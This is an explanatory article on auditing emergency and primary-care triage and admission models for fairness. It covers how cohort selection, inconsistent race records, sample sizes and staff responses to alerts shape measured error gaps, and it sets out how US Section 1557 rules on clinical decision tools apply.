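The third step can change the results more than any correction to the model. Lett et al. and Licoppe et al. both studied admission models using the Boston emergency records, but selected different visits.

| | Lett and colleagues | Licoppe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 160,016 | 376,211 |
| Admitted, all patients | 29.5% | 37.2% |
| Admitted, White | 38.8% | 43.4% |
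| Admitted, Black | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Admitted, Hispanic | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Admitted, Asian | 34.7% | 31.1% |

The hospital admitted White patients 2.8 times as often as Black patients in the first selection and 1.5 times as often in the second. If a model missed 26% of admitted patients and raised false alarms for 26% of the others, regardless of race, its precision would be 64% for White patients and 31% for Black patients in the first selection, and 69% and 53% in the second. An auditor would report a precision gap of 33 points using the first selection or 15 points using the second, even though the hospital and the error rates were the same.

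Licoppe and colleagues started with 425,087 visits and dropped about 49,000 with missing values or vital signs outside a plausible range. Their temperature range, 96 to 104 °F (35.6 to 40 °C), leaves out some patients with severe infections or heatstroke. Staff may also skip some triage measurements when a patient needs immediate treatment. These exclusions probably remove some of the sickest patients, but they don't seem to have changed the racial gap much, because it was about as wide in the slightly larger selection that Coggan and colleagues used.

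The selection by Lett and colleagues is the unusual one. It has no category for other or unknown race, so it must leave out those visits, but that can't explain why the admission rate for Black patients is so low. Compared with the other study's selection, it has 60% as many visits by Black patients who went home, but only 24% as many by Black patients who were admitted. For White patients, the figures are 47% and 39%, so the selection is missing a larger share of Black patients' admissions than of White patients'.

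The patient counts suggest a possible cause. Lett and colleagues list 38,699 adults with an admission and 51,306 with a discharge, which add up to exactly the 90,005 adults in the study, so no adult is in both counts. Many should be, because over nine years many adults must have been discharged after one visit and admitted after another. In the study's data on children, which cover a single summer, 664 patients are in both.

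The table may simply count each adult once. But if the selection excluded everyone who was admitted on one visit and discharged on another, a patient with one admission and three discharges would be left out. This would affect frequent visitors most, and Lett and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to be repeat visitors. It would also select patients partly by the outcomes of later visits, which are unknown at triage.

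An auditor can avoid most of this by starting with every visit the tool would score and handling missing measurements the way the live tool does. If some visits must still be excluded, the audit should show how many each exclusion removed, by group and by outcome. In the Boston studies, a table of these counts would have shown the difference immediately.

### Whether the recorded group is right

The fifth step depends on race records that are often inconsistent. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, examined repeat visits at 42 Michigan hospitals between late 2018 and late 2021. The recorded race or ethnicity differed between visits for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children, even though the study compared only visits within the same hospital or health system.

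These averages hide large differences between groups. The study gives each group's share of the inconsistent records, and dividing by the group's size gives a rate:

| First recorded as | Share with a different record later |
|---|---|
| White adults | 0.8% |
| "Other" adults | 15% |
| Multiracial adults | 38% |
| Black children | 5% |
| "Other" children | 22% |

The miss rate for multiracial adults would depend heavily on which visit the auditor took the record from, while the rate for White adults would hardly change.

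Race and ethnicity records can be consistent and still be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared children's records with their parents' reports in three health systems, with 4,333 participants. The recorded race matched exactly in 41% of cases at the worst system and 78% at the best. For ethnicity, the range was 65% to 95%.

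Errors in recorded race usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that a model misses 15% of admitted patients in group A and 25% in group B, but 10% of the patients recorded as A belong to B and 20% of those recorded as B belong to A. The measured miss rates would be 16% and 23%, so the gap would shrink from ten points to seven. In general, if the recording errors have nothing to do with whether the model misses a patient,

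measured gap = true gap × (share of A records that are right + share of B records that are right − 1)

If half of each group's records at a hospital were wrong, the measured gap would be zero. But the errors may not be random. If clerks guess the race of patients who are too ill to answer, the records will be least reliable for the patients who matter most in an audit of critical illness, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

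How researchers group the records also matters. Licoppe and colleagues found 33 different entries for race and sorted them into five categories by the first word of each entry. This put American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whom Lett and colleagues treated as a separate group, into "Other". Movva and colleagues found that performance often varied more within broad racial groups than between them, so an auditor should keep the original entries even if some are too rare to analyse alone. The best way to correct wrong records is to ask patients or parents directly and note that the answer came from them.

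### How many patients an audit needs

Only patients with the event count towards a miss rate, so a large database can still give a very uncertain one. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / number of patients with the event)

To estimate a miss rate of 15% to within three percentage points, an auditor needs about 545 admitted patients in each group (1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.03²). The number of visits this takes depends on the group's admission rate.

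| Event | Base rate | Visits needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, Black patients in Licoppe and colleagues' selection | 28.6% | 1,900 |
| Admission, Black patients in Lett and colleagues' selection | 13.7% | 4,000 |
| Admission, all US visits | 11.5% | 4,700 |
| Intensive care, Kaiser visits | 1.3% | 42,000 |

Lett and colleagues' sample includes 152 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If an existing model missed 15% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about six percentage points either way. Lett and colleagues used half of the visits for training, which leaves about 76 admissions for testing and widens the margin to eight points. A hospital testing a model it has bought can use all of its visits, because it doesn't need to set any aside for training.

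Comparing two groups takes more patients than measuring one. If the true miss rates were 15% and 20%, an auditor would need about 900 admitted patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With fewer patients, a finding of no significant difference mostly means that the audit was too small.

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of an audit for tools that sort requests to family doctors. The label is whether the patient needed an urgent assessment the same day. An auditor could judge this from a clinician's review, an emergency visit within the next two days or the diagnosis of a condition that needs fast treatment. This table uses the paper's invented patient numbers, and the confidence intervals are calculated from them.

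| Group | Needed urgent care | Missed | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| White, most deprived | 180 | 30 | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 90 | 20 | 22% | 15% to 32% |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 80 | 25 | 31% | 22% to 42% |

The difference between the first and last groups is too large to be due to chance. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating whenever the highest and lowest miss rates differ by more than five percentage points, or when any group's miss rate is above 20%. They add that an auditor should also consider uncertainty, which matters a great deal with groups of this size. If the model's true miss rate were 15% in every group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five points about two times in three. A hospital that applied the rule without considering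 uncertainty would spend much of its time investigating differences due to chance, and might start to ignore the warnings.

The best-known Boston admission model misses about 26% of all admitted patients, so it would probably fail the 20% limit for most groups. That limit could be right for an alert for critical illness, but it is too strict for a model that only gives bed managers early notice of admissions. The hospital should set the limit according to the harm it wrote down in the first step.

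Combining traits quickly reduces the number of patients in each group. Five racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and four types of insurance make 160 groups, and even in a perfect audit, about eight of the 160 95% confidence intervals would not contain the true rate. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend treating results for combined groups as exploratory unless they come from large studies at several sites. It seems sensible for a hospital to choose a few combinations in advance, such as those for which other studies have found undertriage, and to check unexpected results in other groups on new data.

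The worked example reports only sensitivity, which isn't enough on its own. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, a news report on a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, also concludes that no single measure is sufficient. Calibration is most useful to check near the threshold, where a small error in the scores changes who gets flagged. This check also needs many patients, because with only 100 patients scoring between 40% and 50%, the observed admission rate has a margin of error of about ten points.

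### Auditing a tool that staff already use

Once staff act on a model's flags, they change the outcomes used to audit it. Suppose 40 patients would need intensive care and an alert flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 40. If doctors respond early and keep ten of the 30 out of intensive care, the records will show 20 correct flags and ten missed patients. Because the alert helped those ten patients avoid intensive care, its miss rate will appear to rise from 25% to 33% and its precision to fall from 30% to 20%.

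If doctors respond to alerts for White patients but ignore the same alerts for Black patients, the model will look worse for White patients, because a correct alert counts as a false alarm when treatment prevents the predicted outcome. An admission model can instead look better than it is. If a doctor admits someone only because the model flagged them, a false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

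The cleanest test is to record the model's scores before launch without showing them to staff, so that the tool can't affect the error rates being measured. After launch, the hospital needs to record each flag, what staff did about it and how long the patient waited, so that it can compare care as well as errors across groups. It could also withhold flags from a random sample of patients, but this becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the flags help.

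Small groups limit how often an audit is worth repeating. A department with 50,000 visits a year and the national admission rate has about 5,750 admissions. A group with 5% of those admissions has fewer than 290 a year, so collecting 545 admissions would take nearly two years. By then, the vendor may have changed the model. Hospitals that use the same version at the same threshold could combine their counts if they also check whether the results differ between sites.

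### How often anyone reports results by group

A small group's miss rate can be much higher than the overall miss rate. If a model misses a share *m* of all admitted patients, and a group makes up a share *w* of admissions, the group's miss rate could be as high as *m*/*w*, or 100% if *m* is larger than *w*. Black patients make up 12% of admissions in the data Lett and colleagues selected, so a model with an overall miss rate of 14% could in theory miss every admitted Black patient.

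*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* makes this point about radiology with a similar calculation. The review collected 545 studies of 252 commercial products, and only 77 (14%) reported performance by sex, age or race. Such reporting had not become more common in recent years despite many calls for it.

Other fields have similar gaps. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and Covid, and none of them evaluated a fairness measure. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies of triage tools in real use, none of which analysed safety by patient group.

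More studies have been done in emergency departments, but they don't provide much more information. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* covered 23 studies, few of which had plans to recalibrate or retrain the model. Five evaluated commercial models whose vendors had not disclosed the design and generally didn't disclose the training population or update policy either. A hospital can still audit such a model using only the scores and its own patients' outcomes. But it will struggle to find the cause of a gap, and it may not know when to repeat the audit unless its contract requires the vendor to announce changes.

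### What US law requires

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule on biased clinical tools in 2024, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through such a tool on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
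- It has a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of those traits.
- For each of those tools, it must make "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination" that results from using it.

Insurance isn't one of the traits listed in the rule. If a hospital found that a model missed far more uninsured patients than insured ones, the rule wouldn't require it to act unless the gap also amounted to discrimination by race or another listed trait. An audit should still include insurance because there is evidence that hospitals admit uninsured patients less readily.

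Language is partly covered, because *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the eCFR's text of the wider rule, defines national origin to include the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. The Fort Worth waiting-time model used patients' language, race and sex, so it would probably fall under the second and third duties on several grounds.

The rule applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, which includes nearly every US hospital. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm alert, stresses that a tool doesn't have to be automated to be covered. The definition covers any method that supports clinical decisions, so the ESI should count, as should a machine learning model that replaces it. It is less clear whether a list that only bed managers see would count,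 and a forecast of how many beds the wards will need tonight probably wouldn't.

The ban on discrimination took effect with the rest of the rule on July 5, 2024. Hospitals had another 300 days, until May 1, 2025, to comply with the duties to identify tools and reduce risk. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025), another law firm's alert, gives the May date for the general ban as well, but the rule's schedule postpones only those two duties.

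#### What counts as a reasonable effort

The rule doesn't specify an error measure, a sample size or a maximum gap between groups. In a letter about AI and discrimination, HHS confirms that it doesn't prescribe the steps a hospital must take to identify risks. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether a tool should have equal miss rates across groups or be calibrated within each, and a hospital could defend either. The rule doesn't explicitly require a subgroup audit, but a hospital that had never measured its tool's errors by race, sex or age would struggle to argue that it had made a reasonable effort.

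A weakness of the second duty is that it depends on a tool's inputs rather than its outputs. Licoppe and colleagues' race-blind model had a higher miss rate for Black patients than for White patients, but the duty would cover it only because it used age and sex. Nearly all triage models use age, so few will fall outside the duty in practice. It is less clear whether the duty covers a language model that reads a nurse's note, because the note may mention the patient's age and sex without either being a separate input. The general ban applies to every tool, whatever its inputs.

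The rule could also limit how a hospital fixes a gap. Giving Black patients a lower threshold would reduce their miss rate, but it would also treat two patients with the same score differently because of race. The rule lets hospitals take voluntary "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome the effects of past barriers to care, but does not specify whether a separate threshold would qualify. Improving the model's inputs or lowering the threshold for everyone carries less legal risk.

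If HHS's Office for Civil Rights finds that a hospital has discriminated, it can require the hospital to remedy the effects, including for people who are no longer patients there. A hospital with at least 15 employees must name someone to coordinate its compliance with Section 1557. That coordinator would be an obvious choice to receive the audit results, because the team that bought the tool has an interest in keeping it.

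The duties fall on the hospital that uses a tool. The rule does not cover a vendor that receives no federal health funding, even if its model caused the problem. Hospitals therefore have good reason to ask for results by group before they buy and insist on access to the scores afterwards.

#### The 2025 court ruling

In *Tennessee v. Kennedy* (October 2025), a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and HHS has confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force. The duties on race, sex and age therefore survive, but the ruling makes it doubtful that HHS could act under this rule against a tool that treated transgender patients differently.

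The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Once the provisions for that category apply, developers and the hospitals using the tools will both have legal duties.
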